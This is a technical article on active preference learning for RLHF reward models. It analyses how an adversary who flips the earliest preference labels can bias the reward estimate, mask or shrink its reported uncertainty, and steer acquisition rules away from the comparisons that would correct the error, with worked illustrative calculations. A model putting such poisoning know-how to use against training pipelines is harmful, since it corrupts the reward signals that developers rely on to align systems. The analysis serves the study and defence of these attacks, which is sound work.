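# How Early Corrupted Preference Labels Bias Later Queries in Active Preference Learning

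## The active preference loop and the problem of an early corrupted label

In active preference learning, an algorithm learns what people prefer from comparisons that it chooses for them to label. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model converts their choices into scores, and further training pushes a system towards outputs with high scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to work on preference-based reinforcement learning from 2011, and lists applications in robotics, games and image generation besides language models. In active preference learning, the algorithm chooses each new comparison using a model fitted to the earlier answers, so a false answer near the start may distort both the model and the choice of later comparisons.

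### Preference labels and the reward model

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a warning that political positions change. The annotator preferred the GPT-4 answer.

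A reward model gives each answer a score, which nobody observes directly. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Suppose, with scores invented for illustration, that the GPT-4 answer has 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Adding ten points to both scores leaves it at 0.73, because only the difference enters the formula, so preference labels can only ever pin down relative scores. And about 27 honest annotators in 100 would pick the lower-scored answer. One surprising label is therefore no proof of tampering.

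Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers the language model computes from the prompt and the answer. The fit is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Each label pushes the weights in proportion to the gap between the label and the predicted probability. When the prediction is 0.73, an uncorrupted label for GPT-4 pushes with strength 0.27. A corrupted label, one that an adversary has reversed, pushes the other way with strength 0.73, or 2.7 times as hard. The same weights are used for every prompt, so if one of the features measures brevity, a flip in favour of "Jacob Zuma" also raises the scores of two-word answers to questions unrelated to South Africa.

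### One round of the loop

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write the active preference loop as a short algorithm. With the starting data spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Collect seed labels, the labels that exist before the acquisition rule starts to choose.
2. Fit the reward model to them.
3. Score a pool of unlabelled comparisons with the acquisition rule, and pick the highest-scoring batch.
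4. Send the batch to annotators and add their answers to the dataset.
5. Refit the reward model to everything collected so far, and return to step 3.

In their experiments, each round started with 500 random prompts. Ten answers per prompt make 45 possible pairs, which gave 22,500 candidate comparisons. They kept a random 20,000 of these for the rule to choose from. Batch sizes ranged from 125 to 1,000. The two rules they recommend worked better with small batches and frequent refits. Small batches also let the first labels influence the selection sooner, which helps only if those labels are correct.

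Designs differ in how they collect their first labels. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, put a warm-up phase before adaptive querying and choose its comparisons from their features alone. Other loops start with no labels and let an untrained model pick the first queries. Either way, there are few other labels to offset an early one. LLaMA 7B produces 4,096 features for each prompt and answer, so a few dozen labels provide no information about most directions in that space and are the only evidence about the directions they do cover.

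The acquisition rule is the formula in step 3, and four kinds are common. Smallest margin, which Shen and colleagues call entropy sampling, picks the comparison whose predicted probability lies closest to 0.5. Parameter variance picks the comparison that tests the least certain combination of weights; Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, compute it as

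$$\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^\top$$

where $z$ is the feature difference of the candidate pair, the sum runs over the pairs already labelled, $p_s$ is the current prediction for each of them, and $\lambda I$ is a small constant term that keeps $H$ invertible. Expected information gain picks the comparison whose answer should, on average, most reduce the entropy of the model's distribution over its parameters. Ensemble disagreement keeps many reward models side by side and picks the comparison on which their predicted probabilities vary most.

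Zhao and Jun object to rules that select pairs only by the width of a confidence interval. If the interval for a score difference is wide but lies wholly above zero, the ranking of the two answers is already settled, and another label for that pair adds little. Their greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the width, and so favours pairs whose ranking is still uncertain.

All of these rules depend on the fitted model, and therefore on every past label. Shen and colleagues also tested a rule that uses the spread of the feature differences instead of predictions. As long as the features stay fixed, a false label cannot affect which query such a rule selects next.

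### Why learners choose their own comparisons

Labels cost money, especially when the annotator has to be an expert, as in Zhao and Jun's example of medical assistance. Random selection can also miss prompts the model needs to learn from. Das and colleagues prove this with a set of N prompts in which all but one test the same direction in feature space. If the learner can collect only T labels, far fewer than N, a random sample will probably miss the remaining prompt. The labels will then all agree with each other, and the fitted model will rank the two answers to the missed prompt in the wrong order. The probability of this is at least 1 − 2T/N, or 98% for 10,000 prompts and 100 labels.

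The idea has become more important with language-model training. Online RLHF keeps collecting comparisons during training, and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) treats choosing them as the central problem there. The largest claimed reduction in labels comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), they sampled sixteen answers to each prompt, scored them with an ensemble of 100 reward-model heads, and queried the pair on which the heads' predicted probabilities varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000. Their widely quoted thousandfold gain at a million labels is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

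*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports results as good as or better than those of static datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels, but the benefit depended heavily on the rule used to select pairs. Selecting pairs by uncertainty alone raised the average benchmark score of the fine-tuned models by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random selection. For training reward models, it did slightly better than random selection, by a margin just within the paper's threshold for noise. The rules that did well for both fine-tuning and reward modeling selected pairs with a large predicted gap in quality.

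These three experimental studies with figures for large models (Shen's, Asghari's and Melikidze's) all used untampered labels from another model, so the label savings hold for labellers with no hostile intent. Using fewer labels also makes a given number of false ones a larger share of the dataset. For example, a hundred false labels make up 0.05% of a dataset of 200,000 and 0.5% of one of 20,000.

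### The threat: false labels first, honest labels afterwards

Let $y_t \in \{0, 1\}$ be the honest answer to query $t$, and let $c_t$ be 1 if an adversary flips it and 0 otherwise. The learner receives $y_t \oplus c_t$. The corruption budget $C$ is the maximum number of flips the adversary can make over the run. Here the adversary uses its whole budget in the first rounds, so every later label is honest. These later labels can still disagree, because honest annotators disagree at the rate the Bradley–Terry formula gives.

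How much damage C flips can do depends on what the adversary knows when making them. *Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) studies classification, where labels are categories rather than preferences, and assumes an oblivious adversary. This adversary decides before the run begins how every possible example will be labeled in each round. It could plan to reverse all answers in the first twenty rounds, for example, because that requires no knowledge of what the learner will ask.

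An adaptive adversary responds to what happens during the run. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the adversary sees each honest preference label before deciding whether to flip it, so it can avoid using its budget on labels that are already wrong. In the South African example, 27 annotators in 100 would pick the worse answer without interference, and an adversary who sees one do so can save the flip for another query. In the paper's setting, the learner gets only one label for each behaviour it tries, so it cannot correct a false label by asking again and taking the majority answer.

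The two works also define corruption differently. Chen and colleagues measure the corruption in each round as the largest shift in label probability over all possible examples, even if the learner requests no label in that round, whereas the 2026 work counts actual flips. A bound in terms of C from one work therefore does not apply directly to the other.

In a realistic worst case, the corrupted labels are concentrated in an active learner's first queries. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022), again on classification, points out that an adversary who corrupts a given share of a pool may be able to make the learner query exactly those examples first. If 1% of a pool of 10,000 is corrupted, the first hundred queries could all be corrupted, whereas a random sample of a hundred would contain about one corrupted example.

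In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a related attack that doesn't change any labels. They planted inputs altered to score high on uncertainty, so that a classifier's acquisition rule would select them, and reached success rates of up to 94% after poisoning 0.5–1% of the data. An adversary who flips early preference labels leaves the inputs unchanged, so the flips can affect selection only through the reward model.

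### Dilution in a fixed dataset, steering in a loop

Most work on flipped preference labels concerns datasets that already exist. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) looks for the smallest set of flips that brings the trained model close to the attacker's target. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers a defender who knows that at most K of N labels are false, has no clean data to check against, and wants a result close to the one that clean labels would have given. In both papers, the comparisons are fixed before the attacker acts, so flipping labels doesn't affect which comparisons are made.

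The effect of a fixed number of flipped labels fades if honest labels keep arriving on the same questions. As another illustration that leaves out random fluctuation, suppose a pair has a true score difference of 1 and an adversary sets its first ten labels to the worse answer. If annotators then keep judging that pair honestly, the estimated difference is −0.55 after 20 total labels, so the worse answer still ranks higher. The estimate rises to 0.65 after 100 labels and 0.96 after 1,000.

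If all ten labels on a pair favor the worse answer, a model fitted closely to them predicts that answer with near certainty. Under the smallest-margin rule, the pair then drops to the bottom of the query ranking, and annotators may never see it again. The share of false labels in the data still shrinks as fast as before, since ten in a thousand is 1% however the learner picked the other 990. But those 990 labels now concern other pairs, and they correct this one only as far as it shares features with them. A weaker attack might have the opposite effect, because one or two flipped labels that make a clear preference look like a near-tie would send the pair to the top of the ranking, and honest annotators would judge it again at once.

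Zhao and Jun's algorithm separates the two kinds of influence unusually well. After its adaptive rounds, it has the annotators label all the comparisons chosen in those rounds again and fits the final reward model only to the new labels, because the confidence bound behind its guarantee does not allow the choice of comparisons to depend on earlier labels. A label flipped in the warm-up phase is therefore absent from the final data, but it still helped determine which comparisons the data include.

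How far a false label can steer a loop also depends on what the loop can choose. The algorithms of Asghari and colleagues and of Melikidze and colleagues go through a fixed list of prompts and select only the pair of answers for each, so a false label cannot make them skip a subject altogether. However, each prompt comes up only once, so no later label revisits the corrupted comparison directly. The algorithm of Das and colleagues also chooses the prompts, which gives it more to gain from good early labels and apparently more to lose from bad ones.

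No published experiment seems to have flipped only the first labels of an active preference loop and then run the loop to the end. The closest warning comes from Chen and colleagues' work on classification. A learner that collects its own data, they argue, may become confident in a wrong belief, choose data based on that belief, and never recover, even after the corruption stops, whereas a learner that sees all the labels recovers as long as corruption grows more slowly than the data. Preference learning has noisier labels, and all its comparisons share one set of weights. These differences could help or hurt recovery. The open question is whether, after a few early flips, the loop still queries the comparisons whose uncorrupted labels would correct the error, or whether the error steers it away from them.

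## How a flipped label changes what the model is unsure about

A fitted reward model estimates which answer scores higher and how much additional labels could change that estimate. A flipped label pulls the estimate the wrong way under every method, but its effect on the uncertainty depends on how the learner computes uncertainty. One flip among three labels can leave the reported uncertainty unchanged, lower it or raise it.

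### Linear regression, where the answers drop out

Suppose annotators gave a number for how much better one answer is than the other, instead of a bare choice. Suppose also that this number equals $z^\top\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where $z$ is the pair's feature difference and $\theta$ the weights. With a normal prior of variance $1/\lambda$ on each weight, the posterior is normal too, with

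$$\hat\theta = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_s z_s z_s^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_s y_s z_s, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\theta) = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_s z_s z_s^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The answers $y_s$ appear in the estimate $\hat\theta$ but not in the covariance, so an adversary who reverses all of them changes the estimate and leaves the covariance unchanged.

Gaussian processes extend this regression from weights to whole functions, and their variance also doesn't depend on the observed values. *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (2022) therefore keeps the standard variance formula, but replaces the usual mean with one that averages repeated observations of the same action to dilute the corruption. A correct variance isn't enough on its own because the usual algorithms also rely on the mean, and *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020)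 shows that they can fail under corruption.

Some preference learners use the label-free covariance even though their labels are binary. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, build a matrix $\Sigma$ from the features of the trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that annotators compare. They measure uncertainty about a pair by drawing the weights twice from a normal distribution centred on the current estimate and averaging the absolute gap between the two predicted score differences. Both draws have the same centre, so the estimate cancels and the average is $\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\sigma_r\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$, where $\sigma_r$ sets the scale of the noise. This formula contains no labels, but a flip can still change which trajectories are compared, because the policies that generate them depend on the learned reward.

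The drawback of this protection is that $\Sigma$ does not reflect how little information a binary label carries when its outcome is nearly certain. Wu and Sun account for this with a constant $\kappa$, the reciprocal of the logistic curve's smallest slope over the allowed score differences, and their error bounds grow with $\kappa$. If differences can range from $-4$ to $4$, $\kappa$ is about 57, whereas the reciprocal of the slope at a tie is only 4.

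### How a flip enters H

The logistic model accounts for how informative each label is, and that gives a flip a way in. Write $u_s = z_s^\top\theta$ for the score difference of pair $s$, and let $y_s$ be 1 if the annotator chose the first answer and 0 otherwise. The negative log-probability of the label is $\log(1+e^{u_s}) - y_s u_s$. Adding the prior gives the loss that the learner minimises:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \sum_s \big[\log(1+e^{u_s}) - y_s u_s\big]$$

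The first derivative is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \lambda\theta + \sum_s (p_s - y_s)\, z_s$$

where $p_s$ is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. The second derivative is the matrix $H$ of the parameter-variance rule:

$$H(\theta) = \lambda I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^\top$$

The label $y_s$ again drops out of $H$, because it multiplies a term that is linear in $\theta$ and so has zero second derivative. Honest and flipped labels therefore give the same $H$ at any fixed $\theta$. But the true weights are unknown, so the learner evaluates $H$ at its estimate $\hat\theta$, as Das et al. and Shen et al. do. The flip changes $\hat\theta$, which changes every $p_s$ and therefore $H$.

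The Laplace approximation replaces the exact posterior over the weights with a normal distribution whose mean is $\hat\theta$ and whose covariance is $H^{-1}$.

The weight $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a tie, 0.24 at $p = 0.6$ and 0.09 at $p = 0.9$. Suppose the model predicts 0.9 for an old pair whose label was not flipped, and a flipped label on a different pair with shared features lowers that prediction to 0.6. The old pair's weight in $H$ rises by a factor of 2.7, so the variance along its direction falls even though nobody has labelled that pair again.

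In a neural reward model, a flipped label can also change the uncertainty by changing the learned features. Shen and colleagues compute $H$ from the features in the network's last hidden layer, and they retrain the whole network after each batch of labels. The feature differences $z_s$ therefore depend on the labels, and so does the matrix $\sum_s z_s z_s^\top$, which in ordinary linear regression depends only on the questions.

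### Three labels on one pair

A case with a single feature is small enough to solve by hand. The numbers are an illustration and come from no published experiment. The weight $\theta$ has prior N(0,1), the pair has $z = 2$, and answer A is truly better. The learner collects three labels on this pair, of which $k$ are honest votes for A and the rest are flips. Setting the first derivative to zero gives

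$$\hat\theta = 2(k - 3p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\hat\theta}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{1 + 12\,p(1-p)}$$

With three flips, $k = 0$ and the solution is $\hat\theta = -0.88$. The model gives A a 0.15 probability of winning a comparison, $H$ is 2.50, and the variance is 0.40. The other cases are calculated the same way.

| Labels on the pair | Estimate of θ | Probability that A wins | Variance of θ | Posterior probability that A is better |
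|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 honest | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 95% |
| 2 honest, 1 flip | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 70% |
| 1 honest, 2 flips | −0.25 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 30% |
| 3 flips | −0.88 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 5% |

The last column comes from integrating the exact posterior numerically. The same integration gives variances of 0.45 and 0.31, while the approximation gives 0.40 and 0.26, so the approximation understates both but keeps their order.

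Labels that contradict each other leave the model with less parameter variance than labels that agree, which is probably the reverse of what most people would guess. Mixed labels keep the prediction near 0.5, where each label is most informative about the size of $\theta$. Any strongly negative $\theta$ fits a unanimous set about equally well, and only the prior limits how negative the estimate becomes. The gap widens with more labels. Ten unanimous flips leave a variance of 0.29, while five flipped and five unflipped labels leave 0.09. In the linear version of the example, with answers coded as +1 and −1, the variance is 1/13, or about 0.08, in all four rows.

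"Distorting the model's uncertainty" can therefore mean several things. Most plainly, the estimate can be wrong, as in the bottom two rows, where the model ranks the worse answer first. The variance can also be wrong, by an amount that depends on the true weight. If the true score difference is 1, then $\theta$ is 0.5, honest annotators choose A 73% of the time, and $H$ evaluated at the truth gives a variance of 0.30. Three flips give 0.40, which is a third too high, and two flips with one honest label give a variance about 12% too low. Three honest labels also give 0.40, so the variance alone can't distinguish them from three flipped ones.

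False confidence can be measured by the probability the model puts on the wrong ranking. After three flips, 95% of the posterior lies on the wrong side of zero, compared with 70% if one of the three labels was honest. The three-flip case has more misplaced confidence despite its larger variance, because its estimate is far enough from zero to outweigh the extra variance. A stricter test is whether a 95% interval for the score difference excludes a tie, which takes six unanimous flips under the Laplace approximation. Das and colleagues prove that, if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the true weights lie with high probability inside an ellipsoid that $H$ defines. Flips break that condition, and the ellipsoid keeps shrinking around the wrong centre as more labels arrive.

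*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, measures false confidence separately from accuracy. It counts a prediction as "confident false" when the intervals for the two answers' scores don't overlap and their order is wrong. This count requires trustworthy labels. Testing a learner on pairs from the corrupted rounds would count its confident mistakes as successes.

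### Reversing every label

The first and last rows of the table mirror each other, and this holds in general. Code each label as $s = +1$ or $s = -1$, so that its probability is $\sigma(s\,z^\top\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Changing the sign of every label and of $\theta$ together leaves every product $s\,z^\top\theta$ as it was. If the prior gives $\theta$ and $-\theta$ the same density, it follows that

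$$P(\theta \mid -s_1, \dots, -s_n) = P(-\theta \mid s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

Reversing all the labels reflects the whole posterior through zero. This holds exactly for any number of features, without a Laplace approximation. The covariance and the width of every interval stay the same, and every predicted probability $p$ becomes $1-p$, including those for unlabelled pairs. Each prediction stays the same distance from 0.5, and the expected information from any new label is unchanged. A model trained only on flipped labels is therefore exactly as confident in the opposite ranking as a model trained on correct labels is in the right one, and no statistic that ignores the direction of the predictions can distinguish the two.

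The conditions for this symmetry are common at the start of a run. Das and colleagues start their estimate at zero, and Shen and colleagues' version of $H$ uses a normal prior centred at zero. If the adversary flips every label in the opening rounds, the dataset contains only flipped labels, so the symmetry applies in full until honest labels are added.

When the prior already leans the right way, flipped labels leave the model with less variance than honest labels would, so the attack doesn't raise an alarm. If the prior in the example is centred at 0.5, the true value, instead of 0, three honest labels leave a variance of 0.48 and three flipped labels leave 0.34. The flipped labels have to pull the estimate back past zero, so it ends nearer to a tie, and with less variance, than it would with honest labels.

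The symmetry remains even when the model estimates which annotators are adversarial. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali et al., 2026) gives each annotator a trust value that multiplies the score difference, so a negative value inverts that annotator's labels. Changing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the label probabilities unchanged. The data alone therefore can't distinguish between a mostly honest group with reward $R$ and a mostly adversarial group with reward $-R$. The paper's algorithm resolves this ambiguity by majority, because it starts with a reward of zero and equal trust in every annotator, so the first update follows the larger group.

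In simulations with 200 random seeds, the learner always found the right sign from this start when three annotators were reliable and one was adversarial, and never when one was reliable and three were adversarial. A large random starting reward made the result depend on chance, with the right sign found in 36% of runs for the first mixture and 62.5% for the second. These simulations gave the learner all the labels at once. In an active loop, an adversary who gives only a small share of the labels over the whole run may still give most of them in the first rounds, when the trust values start to separate.

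An explicit flip rate has the same blind spot. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) models the probability of a recorded preference as

$$q = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of reversed labels. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ and $p$ with $1-p$ gives the same $q$, which is why the paper can identify the rate only below one half. It tested random reversals of up to 20%. If every early label is a flip, the true rate is 1, and the best fit within the allowed range is a reversed reward with hardly any flips.

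Careful Bayesian computation does not help much either. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) reports that small changes to the data can shift a posterior substantially, including in logistic regression for spam detection. Its attacks delete or duplicate records instead of reversing labels, but the finding probably carries over, because computing a posterior exactly does not correct errors in the data.

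### Why ensemble members can agree on a false label

An ensemble uses disagreement between several fitted models in place of the matrix $H$. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the standard recipe, in which the members have the same architecture and training data and differ only in the random seeds that set their starting weights and the order of the data. Every member therefore trains on every flipped label.

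In the one-feature example, the loss has a single minimum, so after three flips all members end at $-0.88$ whatever their seeds. Their disagreement is zero, and they all rank the wrong answer first. Neural networks have many minima, so members trained from different seeds do vary. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and found that their scores differed widely and that they sometimes disagreed about which answer was better. However, seeds can make the most difference where the labels give little information, and a flipped label gives definite but false information about its pair.

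*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) puts this into algebra for a group of $J$ judges scoring the same answer. Split each judge's error into a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$, all independent and centred on zero. Then

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u), \qquad \text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

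The shared part, $c$, cancels out of the disagreement between judges but remains in full in their average, so adding judges doesn't reduce it. The paper is about exploiting flawed judges, but a flipped label that every ensemble member has fitted plays the same role as $c$.

The problem is worse when ensemble members share a network. To save computation, many reward-model ensembles train only small output heads on top of one pretrained model. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a robot dynamics model with five heads on one trunk and found that each member shared 89% of its parameters with every other, so their errors were correlated by construction. The paper could not establish how much independent networks would help, because the ones it tested also differed in size and data order. If the trunk is trained along with the heads, a flipped label also changes the features that every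 head uses.

Bootstrapping gives each member a different random version of the data. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave every label a weight of either 2 or 0 in each member, with equal probability, so each member trained on about half of the labels. In the example with three flips, one member in eight misses all three and stays at the prior's 0.5. The other seven favour the worse answer, with probabilities for A between 0.09 and 0.19. The standard deviation of the members' predictions rises from zero to 0.12, but no member favours A, because resampling can only drop the false labels or count them twice, not add correct ones that were never collected.

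With two flips and one honest label, one member in eight is trained only on the honest label and favours A. The standard deviation rises to 0.22. The variance of $\theta$ between members is 0.27, compared with 0.11 after three flips. The parameter variance from $H^{-1}$ is instead lower with the honest label, at 0.26 compared with 0.40 after three flips. Bootstrapping measures how much the estimate depends on which labels are in the data, so contradictory labels raise the variance between members. $H^{-1}$ depends on how sharply the loss curves around the estimate, and contradictory labels make it curve more sharply, which lowers the variance.

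How much bootstrapping adds is unclear. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) found that it helps when the amount of noise varies a lot across inputs. Otherwise it brought no significant benefit over prior functions, which are random functions that keep members' predictions apart where data are scarce. Preference data should be the favourable case, since Gleave and Irving report that how much people disagreed varied greatly from pair to pair. Yet their own test showed no significant gain. They trained ensembles on labels drawn from a reference model, so that they knew the true preference probabilities, and compared the members' disagreement with their error. Even without an adversary, disagreement was a weak guide to error, with a rank correlation of 0.36 at best. They suspected that fine-tuning every member from one pretrained model had made the members too similar. RewardUQ, four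 years later, also found that a reward model's size and starting point had the largest effect on results.

Experiments with random label noise look more encouraging. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), swapping 15% of the labels between two classes of simulated DNA sequences raised the reported uncertainty for those classes 16- to 64-fold. Uncertainty rose with an ensemble, a Bayesian network and a dropout method. It also rose, though less, for classes whose labels were untouched. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), shuffling labels in image and other datasets raised the models' estimates of uncertainty due to noisy data. Both are classification studies, and at low noise rates most of their labels were still correct, so the false labels conflicted with correct ones on similar examples.

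When the early labels are all flipped, they agree with each other, so none of them looks wrong. In the example, the first conflicting evidence is the fourth label, which is correct. It raises A's probability from 0.15 to 0.30 and reduces the variance from 0.40 to 0.23. The worse answer still ranks first, and whether the acquisition rule requests a fifth label depends on whether it uses the probability or the variance.

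## How the changed uncertainty selects the next comparisons

Acquisition rules use the fitted model to rank questions, and different rules can produce opposite rankings from the same corrupted model. Adding a second feature to the three-label example, again with illustrative numbers, shows this. Pair 1 is the original pair, in which answer A is truly better by a score difference of 1 and the feature difference is 2. Pair 2 compares answers C and D, which differ by 2 on the second feature and have no labels yet. Each weight has prior N(0,1), so a label on one pair gives no information about the other.

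### One corrupted state under eight rules

| Score | Pair 1 after three flips | Pair 1 after two flips and one honest label | Pair 2, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free variance | 0.31 | 0.31 | 4.00 |
| Parameter variance, $z^\top H^{-1}z$ | 1.60 | 1.05 | 4.00 |
| Information score | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Exact expected information gain | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Distance of $p$ from 0.5 (lowest wins) | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0 |
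| Interval width minus predicted gap | 0.72 | 1.50 | 3.92 |
| Bootstrap disagreement | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Largest predicted gap | 1.76 | 0.51 | 0 |

Because of the symmetry between a set of labels and its complete reversal, three honest labels would give the same scores as three flips.

Parameter variance ranks the unanimous flips above the mixed labels, and the information score reverses that order. The information score comes from a rule that Shen and colleagues call past-aware D-optimal design, which picks the comparisons that most enlarge the determinant of $H$. For one candidate pair,

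$$\det\big(H + p(1-p)zz^\top\big) = \det(H)\,\big(1 + p(1-p)\,z^\top H^{-1}z\big)$$

so the rule ranks pairs by $\log(1 + p(1-p)\,z^\top H^{-1}z)$. The product inside the logarithm is 0.20 after three flips and 0.25 after mixed labels. The unanimous case has more variance, but the model is so sure of the outcome that it expects little from another label.

Expected information gain follows the same logic without the normal approximation. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions under each plausible set of weights. *Beyond Labels* (2026) explains the subtraction using neutral words such as "table", which people label inconsistently, so asking again would mostly collect noise. The smallest-margin rule has no such correction, so it can keep selecting a genuinely tied pair indefinitely.

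Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, shown here with a 95% interval, also ranks the mixed labels first, but this depends on the interval's width. Beyond about 5.2 standard errors, the width outweighs the predicted gap, and the rule puts the unanimous flips ahead of the mixed labels. The confidence bound in their proof uses a multiplier of at least 5.25 for a 5% failure rate, so a version using that bound would behave more like the variance rule at this stage.

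*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes ensemble disagreement as the most common uncertainty rule for neural reward models and measures it as the variance of the members' predicted labels. This variance misses even more of the uncertainty than the variance of their probabilities does, because no bootstrap member predicts A after three flips. Pair 2 scores zero because bootstrapping varies only the labels, and pair 2 has none. Giving each member its own random weight from the prior would raise that score to about 0.31.

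In six of the eight rows pair 2 clearly comes first, so under those rules the flips do not affect the very next question. They do affect it under the variance rule if the unlabelled pair is less extreme. With a feature difference of 1.1 instead of 2, pair 2 has a variance score of 1.21, and the variance rule selects pair 1 after three flips but pair 2 after mixed labels. The information score still ranks pair 2 first in both cases.

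### Five rounds with contradicted and uncontradicted flips

A flip is contradicted when honest labels on the same pair disagree with it. In the trace below, C and D are equally good, so honest annotators alternate between them, and they always choose A in pair 1. The model refits after each label. Each cell shows the pair queried, the answer, and the resulting estimate of pair 1's weight. The true weight is 0.5.

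| Round | Three flips, smallest margin | Two flips and one honest label, smallest margin | Three flips, parameter variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.88 | −0.25 | −0.88 |
| 1 | Pair 2, C: −0.88 | Pair 2, C: −0.25 | Pair 2, C: −0.88 |
| 2 | Pair 2, D: −0.88 | Pair 1, A: 0.00 | Pair 2, D: −0.88 |
| 3 | Pair 2, C: −0.88 | Pair 1, A: 0.17 | Pair 1, A: −0.42 |
| 4 | Pair 2, D: −0.88 | Pair 1, A: 0.29 | Pair 2, C: −0.42 |
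| 5 | Pair 2, C: −0.88 | Pair 1, A: 0.39 | Pair 2, D: −0.42 |

Under the smallest-margin rule, whether the error is corrected depends on a single uncorrupted label in the seed data. If the seed data includes that label, the prediction for pair 1 is 0.38, which is close enough to a tie that the rule selects the pair again in round 2, and two more uncorrupted labels put A ahead. Without the label, the prediction is 0.15, and the rule never returns to pair 1 because pair 2 is always closer to a tie.

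The corrected run is somewhat lucky. Honest annotators would choose A four times in a row only about 29% of the time, and other sequences would take longer. The stuck run can also escape by luck. If the first four labels on pair 2 all match, which happens one time in eight, pair 2 looks settled and the rule switches to pair 1. A large pool makes that escape much less likely, because every near-tie would have to look settled at the same time.

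The variance rule selects pair 1 again in round 3, when two labels have lowered pair 2's score from 4.00 to 1.33. The information score does not select pair 1 again until round 5, when it ranks pair 1 only slightly higher, 0.2001 to 0.2000 inside the logarithm. After the contradicted flips, the rules select pair 1 again in a different order. Smallest margin does so in round 2, and the variance rule in round 4 at the earliest.

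Both of these rules only delay the return to pair 1, because its score stays the same while labels lower the scores of its competitors. But the delay grows with the number of competitors. If a hundred untouched features each had a tied pair like pair 2, a loop using the variance rule would use about 200 labels on them before it returned to pair 1, and one using the information score would use about 400. After ten unanimous flips instead of three, these figures rise to about 300 and 1,400, so a loop using the information score and limited to 1,000 labels would stop before it returned to pair 1.

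A batch rule may have to cover every direction, so more competition does not always mean a longer wait. Shen and colleagues' D-optimal rules maximise a determinant, which is zero if the rule has no prior term and the data contain no information along some feature. Their plain version counts only the new batch, so in the two-feature example a batch of two must contain both pairs. Pair 1 therefore gets an honest label in every round, however confident the model is. This guarantee requires a batch at least as large as the number of independent features, and the paper's fast approximation to the determinant may not preserve it.

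### Thresholds that skip the label

Some algorithms decide whether to ask at all. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, give two of them. APPO, the version with a proof, chooses two answers to each incoming prompt and requests a label only if

$$\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z} > \Gamma$$

where $\Sigma$ is the label-free matrix and $\Gamma$ a fixed threshold. Below the threshold it leaves its estimate and its policy unchanged.

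A flipped label does not directly affect this test, but it counts toward a fixed limit. With $\Gamma = 0.3$, pair 1 gets eleven labels, whatever their values. If six of them are flipped, the worse answer has the majority, and pair 1 gets no further labels that could reverse this, because $\Sigma$ only grows and the left side of the test only falls. Labels on pairs with shared features could still change the estimate, though they also count toward the limit.

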